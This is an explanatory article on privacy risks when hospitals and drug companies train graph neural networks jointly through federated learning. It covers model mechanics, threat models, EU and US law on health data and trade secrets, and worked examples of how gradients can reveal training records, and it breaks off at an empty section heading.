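# Privacy risks of federated graph learning across institutions holding molecular or medical graph data

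## How institutions train a shared model on graphs they keep

Federated graph learning trains one machine-learning model on graphs that several organisations hold and do not share with each other. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or patients joined by similar symptoms. Each organisation works out on its own computers how the model should change to fit its records better, and sends only that change to a central server. The server merges the changes and sends back an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and intended it for mobile phones. It also appeals to drug companies and hospitals, because privacy law and commercial rivalry often stop them from pooling their data.

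Each change depends on the records behind it, though, so it carries some information about them. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that if a phone's data are word counts, the non-zero entries of its update can reveal exactly which words the owner typed. How much an institution reveals about its molecules or patients depends on what the records look like, how the model processes them and exactly what the institution shares.

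### Records that are graphs

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbon atoms, one oxygen atom and six hydrogens. Researchers who prepare molecules for machine learning usually leave the hydrogens out. This shrinks the graph a good deal and, as *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) explains, preserves the pattern of bonds among the heavier atoms. Ethanol becomes a chain of three nodes, C-C-O. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond and a 0 elsewhere:

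| | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle carbon | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The order of the atoms is arbitrary. Listing the middle carbon first would move the 1s but leave the molecule the same, so comparing a guessed graph with the true one requires matching up their atoms first.

The matrix contains nothing about which atom is which. That information sits in the node features, a row of numbers for each atom. Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIN*, a study of attacks on graph models, use eight features, which for ethanol come out as follows (counting only bonds within the three-atom graph):

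| Feature | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom type | carbon | carbon | oxygen |
| Formal charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of bonds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bonded hydrogens | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chirality | none | none | none |
| Atomic mass | 12.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Aromatic | no | no | no |
| Hybridisation | sp3 | sp3 | sp3 |

Each atom's features include a count of its hydrogens. One-hot codes represent most of these features. Each code has one slot for every permitted value, with a 1 in the slot that applies and 0 in the rest. Because the list of permitted values is short and usually public, an outsider can enumerate the possible atoms.

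A plain adjacency matrix loses some chemical information, such as whether a bond is single or double. In *Graph neural networks for the prediction of molecular structure-property relationships*, Rittig, Gao and colleagues (2022) add bond features to fix this, but they point out that this type of graph still omits the molecule's three-dimensional shape.

The last part of the record is the label, the measured property that the model learns to predict. Rittig and colleagues train one model on the boiling points of 5,089 molecules (ethanol's is about 351 kelvin) and another on whether a substance is readily biodegradable. A drug company's labels would more likely concern toxicity or the effect on a disease target. Such labels come from expensive experiments, so a firm may guard them as closely as the structures. Drug-like molecules are also larger than ethanol. Those in Tox21, a public toxicity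 collection, average between 18 and 19 atoms.

One kind of medical graph is a brain connection map. Its nodes are regions of one person's brain, its edges record how strongly a scan shows two regions to be connected, and its label might be a diagnosis. Researchers normally divide every brain into the same standard regions, so the list of nodes is public and the sensitive information is in the connections and the diagnosis.

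In a patient similarity network, each node is a person, the features are that person's test results, and an edge joins two people with similar records. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, mention disease prediction from patients' shared symptoms as one use. Health-record graphs mix several types of node. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning*, describe networks that link patients, doctors and prescribed drugs. One molecule or one brain is a whole graph, but one patient in a similarity network is a single node whose edges also involve other people, which matters for privacy.

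### From a graph to a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is among the most widely used. In one GCN layer, every node takes a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours' numbers, multiplies the result by a table of trainable weights, and replaces any negative values with zero. As a formula:

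H′ = σ(Â H W)

H is a table with one row per node, which in the first layer holds the node features, and H′ is the updated table. W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ replaces negative values with 0. Â is the adjacency matrix with 1s placed on its diagonal, so that each node keeps some of its own information, and then scaled. The scaling divides the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of 1s in row i, diagonal included. Kipf and Welling introduced this scaling because repeated layers could otherwise make the numbers grow very large or shrink toward zero.

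With the diagonal filled in, the three rows of ethanol's adjacency matrix contain two, three and two 1s. Suppose the only feature is whether an atom is oxygen, so that the atoms start at 0, 0 and 1, and the single weight is 1. After one layer the values are 0, 0.41 and 0.50, so the oxygen has affected the middle carbon. After a second layer they are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.42, and the oxygen has also affected the carbon at the far end. In general, a network with L layers gives each node information from up to L bonds away. The graph attention network (GAT), another common GNN, replaces the fixed scaling with weights that it learns for each pair of neighbours.

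To make a prediction about the whole molecule, the model combines the atoms' rows into one by adding or averaging them, which is called pooling. Adding them gives 0.92 for the toy example. Real models use many more numbers for each atom, 64 in the networks of Rittig and colleagues and 300 in those that Drencheva and colleagues attack, and pooling produces a vector of the same length. A final linear layer computes the prediction by multiplying each entry of that vector by a weight, adding the products together and adding a constant called the bias. Many models use several layers at this point. For a network of patients there is usually no pooling, because the model has to make a prediction for every node.

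The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. For a boiling point, it can be the squared difference between the predicted and measured values. For a yes-or-no label, it is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct answer. *GraphDLG* (Wei, Gong and colleagues, 2026) writes out every step from the GCN layers to the loss, because its attack works backwards through those steps.

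Training then needs the gradient, which contains one number for each weight in the model. That number measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the weight. A single layer that takes in 300 numbers per atom and outputs 300 has 90,000 weights, so its part of the gradient has 90,000 entries, even if the gradient is computed from a single ethanol molecule.

### One round of training

Suppose two drug companies, one with 8,000 molecules and the other with 2,000, train a shared model through a coordinating server. The server first sends both companies the model's current weights.

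FedSGD is the simpler of the two procedures that McMahan and colleagues describe. Each company runs its molecules through the model, computes the average gradient and sends it to the server. The server averages the two gradients in proportion to each company's number of records, here 0.8 to 0.2. It then multiplies the average by a small step size and subtracts the result from the model's weights, and the next round starts.

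Under FedAvg, each company trains for longer before sending its weights to the server. If both go through their molecules five times in batches of 50, the larger company makes 800 small updates to its copy of the model and the smaller one makes 200. The server then averages their weights in the same proportions. FedAvg was meant to reduce communication, and McMahan and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds.

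Sending weights instead of a gradient hides very little by itself. The server has the weights it sent out, so it can subtract them from the weights it gets back to find the net change. If an institution took only one training step, that change is the gradient multiplied by the step size. After 800 steps, the change combines 800 gradients, each computed on a slightly different version of the model, which makes them harder to separate.

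Each company sends the server a list of numbers, one for each model weight, and a count of its records for the averaging. The adjacency matrices, atom features and labels stay with the company. He, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), who built the benchmark *FedGraphNN*, note that the server can average without any information about the structure of anyone's graphs. This does not rule out the server inferring that information from what it receives. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) state in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the basic procedure comes with no formal guarantee of privacy.

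An institution's exposure depends partly on how many records are behind each update and how often the institution reports. The original FedSGD averages over all of a client's data, whereas Drencheva and colleagues study a gradient that comes from one graph. McMahan and colleagues expected a sum of many gradients to be a harder target, though not a safe one. Federations of organisations typically have between 2 and 100 members, according to Avent and colleagues, and the server can address each member by name in every round. Unlike a phone, which may contribute once as one of millions, a hospital sends repeated updates under its own name.

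### Four ways of dividing the data

Drug companies with collections of molecules and hospitals with collections of brain connection maps fit the simplest arrangement, in which every client holds many complete graphs. No edges connect one graph to another, so each counts as a separate example. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) observe in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* that training can then use much the same tools as for images or text. The main technical difficulty is that the collections differ. One firm's molecules may look little like another's, which can pull the shared model in conflicting directions.

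Patient networks are harder to train on, because each hospital may hold a piece of one large graph. One example, from He and colleagues, is predicting infections from patient networks spread over several healthcare facilities. A patient at one hospital may be linked to a patient at another, and if neither hospital can see the other's records, that edge is missing from the training data. The GCN layer then combines each patient's numbers with those of an incomplete set of neighbours, and Xia and colleagues warn that the results will be biased. To fill the gap, hospitals have to exchange information about the patients who have links to other hospitals, often the rows of numbers that the network has computed for them. Bourgerie and colleagues add that this exchange has to continue when the trained model is in use. Hospitals therefore share more than institutions do in the molecular case, and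 the shared information concerns identifiable nodes.

It is also possible to divide a graph so finely that each client holds a single node and its immediate surroundings. This suits a social network in which every user's device keeps that user's own contacts, and it could suit patients' phones or home monitors. Hospitals and drug companies do not naturally fit it. (There is a similar-sounding scheme, which Xia and colleagues call graph structured federated learning, that treats the institutions themselves as nodes. The data inside them need not be graphs at all.)

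In vertical division, the clients hold different features of the same nodes, whereas in the three arrangements so far they hold different records with the same features. For example, a hospital has a person's medical records and an insurer has the same person's claims, or two specialised hospitals treat the same patients for different diseases. Wu and colleagues note that the parties must first work out which of their records belong to the same person, preferably without revealing the rest. Training then requires them to exchange intermediate results for individual people, not just one update averaged over many. Bourgerie and colleagues consider vertical division more prone to leakage for that reason.

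Most of the research simulates these divisions. The benchmark by He and colleagues splits 36 datasets, 34 of them already public, among simulated clients. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it shows little about how real hospitals' graphs overlap.

### Who could be watching, and what they could learn

Avent and colleagues sort the possible observers by where they stand in the system. With the eavesdropper that Wei and colleagues assume, the list is:

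| Observer | What the observer sees |
|---|---|
| The server | Each client's update in each round, and every version of the model |
| Another client | Its own updates, and each version of the model that it receives |
| An eavesdropper | Whatever passes over the connection between a client and the server |
| A later user of the model | The finished model's answers, and sometimes its weights |

The server can see more of the clients' updates than any other party, unless the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of their updates to the server. An eavesdropper who can read a client's connection could see as much of that client's updates as the server does. Ordinary encryption should prevent this, so results about eavesdroppers are perhaps best read as applying to the server, or to someone who has broken into it.

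How much a client can learn about another client's update depends heavily on the size of the federation. In the example above, the smaller drug company knows its own gradient and the model before and after each FedSGD round. Given the step size and the record counts, it can subtract its own contribution and recover its only partner's gradient exactly. With twenty companies, the same subtraction would leave a combination of the other nineteen gradients. Later users are the most numerous group but have the least information, because they never see an update. They have black-box access if they can only submit queries and white-box access if they hold the weights.

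Any of these parties may be honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure and studies what it legitimately receives. A malicious party departs from the procedure. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes how a malicious server may alter the weights or even the design of the model it sends to clients. An honest-but-curious attacker has a harder task, but its success is arguably more worrying for institutions, since the other members would have no irregularity to notice.

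The most complete privacy loss is the exposure of a whole record, such as the structure of a drug company's undisclosed molecule, perhaps with its test result, or a hospital patient's features or brain connection map. Membership disclosure is narrower, because the attacker already has a particular record and learns only whether it was in the training data. This can still do harm. If a model was trained only on people with HIV, confirming that someone was among them discloses their diagnosis. A competitor could also test whether a compound of interest is in a rival's collection.

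One privacy risk specific to graphs is that an attacker can learn that two nodes in someone else's graph share an edge, for instance that two patients have similar records or were in contact. This matters mainly for patient networks, where an edge is a fact about two people. In a molecule, a single bond means little without the rest of the structure.

The attacker may also learn a statistic about the institution, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain condition, or the family of compounds that makes up most of a company's collection. Such a statistic can be commercially useful even if it reveals no individual record.

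These losses differ in who can cause them and what the attacker must already have. According to *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), both participants and the server can infer membership and group properties if they have some auxiliary data, while only the server can recover training inputs and labels, and it needs no auxiliary data to do so. That division came from work on other kinds of data and is less clear for graphs. The attack of Wei and colleagues recovers training records using auxiliary graphs, which may be the attacker's own, public, or even randomly generated.

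## Why molecular and medical graphs are not pooled

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) broadly explains why hospitals need federated learning for patient graphs. It is usually not the reason drug companies need it for molecular graphs, because the GDPR covers information about people and a chemical structure is information about a substance. Drug companies keep their compounds from each other because rivals could profit from seeing them, though technical papers often cite the GDPR even for molecules. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022), a risk analysis of joint training by drug companies, notes in a footnote that "privacy" usually refers to personal data and that the companies' compounds are not personal data.

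A company may disclose its compounds to anyone it chooses, on whatever terms it can negotiate. A hospital has less freedom with patient data because it cannot waive its patients' rights, and a contract with another hospital does not make an unlawful transfer lawful.

### What privacy law requires for patient graphs

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable human being. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Replacing names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, does not make data anonymous on its own, since whoever keeps the list of codes can still restore the names.

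Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent, medical care, or scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. Countries may add their own conditions, so a study across several countries may have to follow different rules in each.

The prohibition can also cover data that look harmless. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, recalls a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on mixed datasets. Under that ruling, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary items together and cannot separate them at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. A graph of which patients shared a ward might be ordinary personal data, but attaching a diagnosis to one node could bring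 the whole graph under Article 9.

Hospitals do still pool records for research, with consent or under a research law, but the process can be slow and permission often covers only one project.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors. The rule does not cover de-identified records, and a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, fingerprints and most dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person documents that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is very small, even by combining the data with other reasonably available information.

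Safe Harbor is a checklist that suits tables, where each identifier has its own column. Edges are not on the list, although it ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. An expert can take the edges into account, but has to judge what other data a recipient might compare them with.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will oblige hospitals and other holders to make records available for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms. Researchers will apply to a national access body for a permit, analyse the records in a secure computing environment and take out only non-personal results. Patients will be able to opt out. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029, and those for genomic data and some other categories from March 2031.

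This somewhat weakens the claim that European law leaves hospitals no alternative to federated learning, because an access body could bring records from several hospitals together in one secure environment. But the limit on what can leave that environment creates a problem if two countries each keep their own environment and train a model jointly, because every update that crosses between them is an export. Each update would presumably have to count as non-personal data, and whether gradients do is contested.

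### Recognising a patient in a graph without names

Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, tested whether a brain connection map is distinctive enough to identify the person it came from. They used data from 126 people in the Human Connectome Project, which scanned each person on two days, at rest and during tasks. They divided every brain into the same 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 connection strengths per scan.

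They then took one person's map from the second day, compared it with all 126 maps from the first day and picked the most similar. With two resting scans, they picked the right person about 93% of the time, against less than 1% by chance. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 87% when the two scans came from different activities. For resting scans, it rose to about 99% when they used only the connections within two networks toward the front of the brain. An attacker can compare two maps entry by entry because the regions are the same in every map.

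The result has limits because every scan came from the same project and the right person was always among the 126 candidates. Different scanners or a much larger pool of people would make identification harder. The attacker also needs a second map labeled with the patient's name. A stranger is unlikely to have one, but another hospital in the same federation may well have scanned the same patient.

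The pattern of links around a person in a patient network could also identify them. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) matched an anonymous graph of Twitter users to a graph of Flickr users by the pattern of connections alone, and re-identified about a third of the people known to have accounts on both, with an error rate of 12%. To do the same with a hospital's patient network, an attacker would need another graph in which the same patients have roughly the same links. That is conceivable for a network of contacts between people, but less so for a similarity network, whose edges depend on test results that few outsiders have.

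These studies make Safe Harbor an uncertain basis for sharing brain maps, because a map could still contain a unique characteristic of the patient after the hospital removes every name and date. Under the GDPR, whether the map is personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to have another scan of the same patient to match it with.

### Why drug companies keep their compounds secret

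The Court of Justice's ruling on vehicle identification numbers, case C-319/22, offers a useful test of whether a molecule can be personal data. Schüßler's *Decoding Data* explains that such a number is not personal data as such, but becomes personal data for someone who reasonably has the means to link it to a person. A compound in a drug company's screening collection usually cannot be linked to a person in this way. But researchers designed the drug milasen for a single child's genetic mutation and named it after her, so its structure is information about her health. Trial records that connect a compound to participants, or a laboratory notebook that names the chemist who made it, also contain personal data. A table of structures and test results without such links contains no personal data, and the GDPR does not protect companies' own information.

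Companies rely on trade secrecy to protect data on compounds that patents do not yet cover. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive protects information that is secret and has commercial value because it is secret, if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. The protection needs no registration and has no expiry date, but it ends once the information becomes generally known. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ten drug companies in the MELLODDY federation treat their compound data as trade secrets because patents do not yet cover the vast majority of the compounds.

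Patent law gives companies another reason not to disclose molecular structures. An invention must be new to qualify for a European patent, and anything available to the public before the filing date counts against it, including the applicant's own publications. American law gives inventors a year's grace for their own disclosures. Filing early also has drawbacks, because the usual 20-year term runs from the filing date and patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. A company therefore has reason to wait until it knows which compounds matter, and it has to keep the structures secret until it files.

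A leak inside a federation would not necessarily destroy a structure's novelty, because a structure recovered by a member who has agreed to keep it confidential has not become public. Novelty is at risk if that member publishes the structure, or if the attacker is an outsider with no duty of confidentiality. Commercial damage can begin as soon as a competitor knows the structure, even before it is published.

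A single structure can reveal a lot to a competitor's chemists. For example, many cancer drugs block enzymes called kinases, and a typical kinase drug contains a flat, nitrogen-containing ring that fits the pocket where the enzyme normally binds ATP. A chemist who sees this ring in an unfamiliar compound can guess the family of target, and can often narrow the guess by looking up similar published compounds. The competitor then knows that the company has a programme in this area, which it may not have known before. Several variants of the compound would reveal more, because the part that varies is probably the part the company's chemists are trying to improve. If test results leak as well, the competitor also learns which changes worked.

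Pejo and colleagues warn that evidence of a single compound in a company's training data could indicate which drugs the company is experimenting with. In their risk analysis, Oldenhof and colleagues give the maximum severity rating to a rival learning that a company uses a particular compound, because this may reveal the company's business strategy. According to Pejo and colleagues, bringing a drug to market costs 1.9 billion euros on average and often takes more than ten years, and only 11% of the candidates that enter clinical trials win approval.

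Most compounds fail, and companies keep those secret too. A competitor who learns that a whole series damages the liver can avoid making it, and saves the money that the first company spent finding out. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, includes the results of expensive research proving that a process does not work in its definition of a trade secret. A failed compound may also differ by only a few atoms from one that the company is still developing, so disclosing it can reveal the current series. Some failed compounds later prove useful for another disease. Zidovudine, first made in the 1960s as a possible cancer drug, became the first approved treatment for HIV in 1987. Successful compounds eventually appear in patents, but failed ones may never be published, so a federation's training data probably contain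 many structures that outsiders could not find elsewhere.

Competition law can limit what companies share even when they are willing. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and rivals that exchange sensitive research plans may violate it.

### Earlier attempts to share molecules in code

Well before federated learning, drug companies looked for ways to share their chemical knowledge without revealing their structures. The usual idea was to exchange descriptors, which are numbers computed from a molecule's structure, such as its weight or how many times a certain chemical group appears. A partner could train a model on the descriptors and test results without seeing the molecules. At an American Chemical Society symposium around 2005, and in papers that followed, chemists debated whether such an exchange could be safe.

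*Why relevant chemical information cannot be exchanged without disclosing structures* (Filimonov and Poroikov, 2005) argues that shared numbers must carry information about a compound's structure if they are to help predict its activity, and that anyone can use that information to search for the compound or its close relatives. Filimonov and Poroikov thought this risk alone would deter companies from sharing, even if the search did not always succeed.

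Tetko, Abagyan and Oprea (2005), in *Surrogate data*, agreed that descriptors could reveal the molecules they describe. They calculated that specifying a molecule can take less than one bit per atom. At one bit per atom, a 30-atom molecule would need 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion structures. A single descriptor written to ten digits can take ten billion values, so in principle one descriptor could identify the molecule.

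One proposed alternative is for a company to train a model on its secret compounds, use it to predict the properties of other molecules, and share those molecules along with the predictions it considers reliable. In a test on lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat, models built from these surrogate data predicted about as well as models built from the original data. The secret structures never leave the company, but the shared predictions come from a model trained on them, so the method's safety depends on how much those predictions reveal about the structures.

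Many companies continued to rely on fingerprints, which seemed harder to reverse. The extended-connectivity fingerprint assigns each atom a number, then repeatedly combines it with the numbers of its neighbours, reaching one bond further each time, much as a graph neural network does. Each resulting number represents a small fragment of the molecule. A hash function turns it into a seemingly random number that determines the fragment's slot in a long list. The fingerprint records which slots are occupied, or how many times. Because several fragments can share a slot and the list does not show how the fragments fit together, chemists often assumed that nobody could reconstruct the molecule.

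Le, Winter and colleagues (2020) showed that assumption was wrong with *Neuraldecipher*. They trained a neural network to turn a fingerprint into a compact code, which a second, previously trained network turned into a structure. They didn't need to undo the hash function, because anyone can compute fingerprints for molecules whose structures are public and use the pairs as training data. From fingerprints with 4,096 slots that recorded counts, they recovered up to 69% of about 112,000 test molecules exactly. They recovered fewer from shorter fingerprints, which lose more information.

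The companies that Pejo and colleagues describe also train on fingerprints, and the paper's example uses 32,000 slots, far more than in that experiment. The researchers therefore assume that anyone who obtains a fingerprint can recover the compound. This may slightly overstate the danger, since the reported attack missed nearly a third of its targets even in the best case, but it is a sensible assumption for a company whose loss would be permanent. People trusted fingerprints because no one knew how to reverse them, until someone trained a network to do it, and trust in federated learning could fail in the same way.

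### Whether updates and models are personal data

If a hospital's model update is personal data, sending it to a server is a transfer of health data, and federated learning has not removed the legal problem that led hospitals to choose it. The same applies to sharing the finished model. The issue seldom arises for models of molecules. The EDPB's opinion covers only models trained with personal data, so contracts and trade secret law govern who may receive an update about compounds.

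According to the EDPB, a trained model is not automatically anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its weights and may be recoverable even though the weights look nothing like the original records. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, including their cost, the available technology and any extra information an attacker may have. They can expect a model that anyone can download to be more resistant to attack than one that stays inside a company.

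This standard is hard for a hospital to meet, because a low average risk is not enough if the data of one patient with a rare disease can still be recovered. Test results also have limited value because, as the EDPB points out, withstanding today's well-known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

The opinion concerns trained models. Guidance on the updates comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS advises against assuming that gradients or weights are anonymous and asks each organisation to assess its own case. It considers federated learning less risky than exchanging the records, and expects reconstruction to be complicated and to recover only a fraction of the training data. In the UK, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024)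 similarly tells organisations to assess whether an attacker could learn about individuals from gradients, a single client's update or changes in the model over time.

A later judgment gives hospitals a better argument. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EDPS held that Deloitte had received personal data and that the agency should have told the people concerned. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, ruled on the dispute, EDPS v SRB. According to the court's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the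 agency, which could match the codes to names. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data.

The operator of a federation's server may be in Deloitte's position. It receives millions of averaged numbers and has no list of patients. To identify someone, it would have to reconstruct a record from the update and then find out whose it is. The Court of Justice of the EU also accepted that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. On this reading, an update averaged over thousands of patients could be personal data for the hospital but not for the server's operator.

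Parts of the judgment also support the opposite view. The hospital still has the original records, so it cannot treat the update as anonymous merely because the server's operator can. Data that seem impersonal may become personal, indirectly even for the sender, when the sender passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned. In a federation, the server sends the improved model to every member, and some members may have treated the same patients. The Court also held that an organisation's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depends on whether the organisation itself can identify those people when it collects the data. A hospital would therefore be wise to tell patients about the federation whether or not the server's operator can identify them.

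Researchers disagree about how to read the ruling. The Swedish National Data Service's *A new EU ruling may offer a more nuanced view* describes some who expect certain coded research data to count as anonymous for recipients with no realistic way to re-identify anyone. Others think the Court was only spelling out how strict the assessment has to be. In federated learning, the argument for anonymity is fairly strong if the server receives only the sum of many hospitals' updates, but weak if a client sends a gradient computed from one brain map.

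### The proposal to change the EU's definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of the first reading into law as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the new definition would not treat information as personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. The Commission's text adds that the information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This addition matters for a federation because a server that could not identify patients would have a clearer case for treating updates as non-personal, even if it then passed the merged model to hospitals that could.

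Supporters say the change writes the Court's judgment into the statute. Europe's privacy regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers to reject it in a joint opinion in February 2026, arguing that it departs from the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus* reports that they also objected to letting the Commission decide what no longer counts as personal data after pseudonymisation. Their objection about the case law has some force, because the Court did take later recipients into account when it discussed whether a transfer involves personal data.

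National governments have sided with the regulators on the definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. They had opposed the new definition since February, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their text keeps the existing definition and, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. It also provides some exemptions for scientific research. These may matter more to hospitals than the Commission's proposed exception for residual sensitive data in AI training sets, since health data are hardly residual in a hospital's training set.

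None of this is law yet. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027. Until a new law takes effect, hospitals have to apply the current definition and the Court's judgment to each federation they join.

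## What a gradient reveals, by calculation

Whether an update exposes a patient or a trade secret depends on how much of the underlying record someone can work out from it. For some parts of a neural network, anyone with the update and the model can do this by arithmetic alone, without guessing or using other data. The simplest case is a linear layer, which computes the final prediction in most graph models.

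### Dividing one gradient by another

Suppose a linear layer has one output, its input is (2, 0, 1), and the error, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with the output, is 0.3. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice as much, because the first entry of the input is 2. The gradient for that weight is therefore 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The same reasoning gives 0 for the second weight and 0.3 for the third. A change in the bias changes the output by the same amount, so the bias gradient equals the error.

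| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Dividing the three weight entries by the bias entry gives (2, 0, 1), which is exactly the input. The attacker does not need the label or the current weights. A layer with many outputs has a row of weights and a bias for each one, and the same division works for any output with a non-zero bias gradient.

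Removing the layer's bias helps only a little. The attacker then recovers the input multiplied by an unknown number, but if the input consists of one-hot codes, the positions of the zeros still show which slots are occupied.

### Two records in one gradient

A second record, (1, 1, 0), has an error of −0.1, so its weight gradient is (−0.1, −0.1, 0) and its bias gradient is −0.1. Adding the two records' gradients gives a weight gradient of (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Their ratio is now (2.5, −0.5, 1.5), which matches neither record. Averaging instead of adding would halve all four gradient numbers and leave the ratio unchanged.

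The ratio still carries information about both records. Bouros and Liavas (2026) show in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that it is a weighted sum of the inputs whose weights always add up to 1. Each record's weight is its error divided by the total error, here 1.5 for the first record and −0.5 for the second. The ratio is therefore a point on the straight line through the two records. If another output of the same layer has an error of 0.2 for each record, its ratio is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), a second point on the same line. Two outputs are enough to find the line, but not the records' positions on it.

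Knowing the format of the data can identify the records on this line. Every point on it has the form (2 − t, t, 1 − t). If the entries must be non-negative whole numbers, t can only be 0 or 1, and those two values give the two records. The attack is easier in this small example because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as records are added. Still, the example suggests that averaging protects atom features, which come from a short list of permitted values, less well than it protects data such as blood test results.

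The attacker can often work out the number of records too. The rank of a table of numbers is the most rows one can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Bouros and Liavas point out that the rank of a linear layer's weight gradient normally equals the number of records in the batch, as long as the layer is large enough and the records and their errors are independent.

### A patient blended with their neighbours

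A GCN layer combines each node's features with those of its neighbours before multiplying by the weights, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the combined features. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Du and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the first layer of a network that makes a prediction about one node, provided the layer has a bias.

Take a patient who is linked to two others, neither of whom has any other links. With the self-connections included, the patient's row of the adjacency matrix has three 1s and each neighbour's row has two. The GCN scaling then gives a blend of 1/3 of the patient's own features and 1/√6, or about 0.41, of each neighbour's. Suppose one feature is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for everyone else:

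| Who has diabetes | Blended value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| The patient only | 0.33 |
| One neighbour only | 0.41 |
| The patient and one neighbour | 0.74 |
| Both neighbours | 0.82 |
| All three | 1.15 |

An attacker who knows the pattern of links and calculates 0.41 learns that the patient does not have diabetes and that exactly one neighbour does, but not which one. With a continuous measurement such as blood glucose, many combinations of values would give the same blend, and the attacker would have to guess among them.

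GraphSAGE, another common GNN, gives less protection. It has one table of weights for a node's own features and another for the average of its neighbours' features. Sinha and colleagues show that dividing the gradient of the first table by the bias gradient gives the patient's own features exactly. A hospital would probably choose between a GCN and GraphSAGE for accuracy, without realising that the choice also affects how directly a patient's record can leak.

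The proof follows the loss only through the target patient's row, which is exact if the network has one graph layer. With two layers, the neighbours' first-layer results also affect the prediction, so each neighbour contributes its own blend, with its own error. The ratio is then a mixture of several blends, as it was for two records in a batch. Training on many patients at once mixes them further.

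Sinha and colleagues also consider an attacker, such as a second hospital treating the same patients, that already has every node's features and wants the edges. GraphSAGE's two tables again help the attacker, who can use the known features to work out the errors from one gradient, then use those errors to work out from the other gradient whose features each node averaged. This is possible only if no node's features are a combination of the other nodes' features. Patients with long and varied records may meet that condition, but molecules often do not, because they contain the same kind of atom several times. The molecules in MUTAG, a standard collection for predicting whether a compound causes mutations, did not meet it.

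### The pooled vector and the test result

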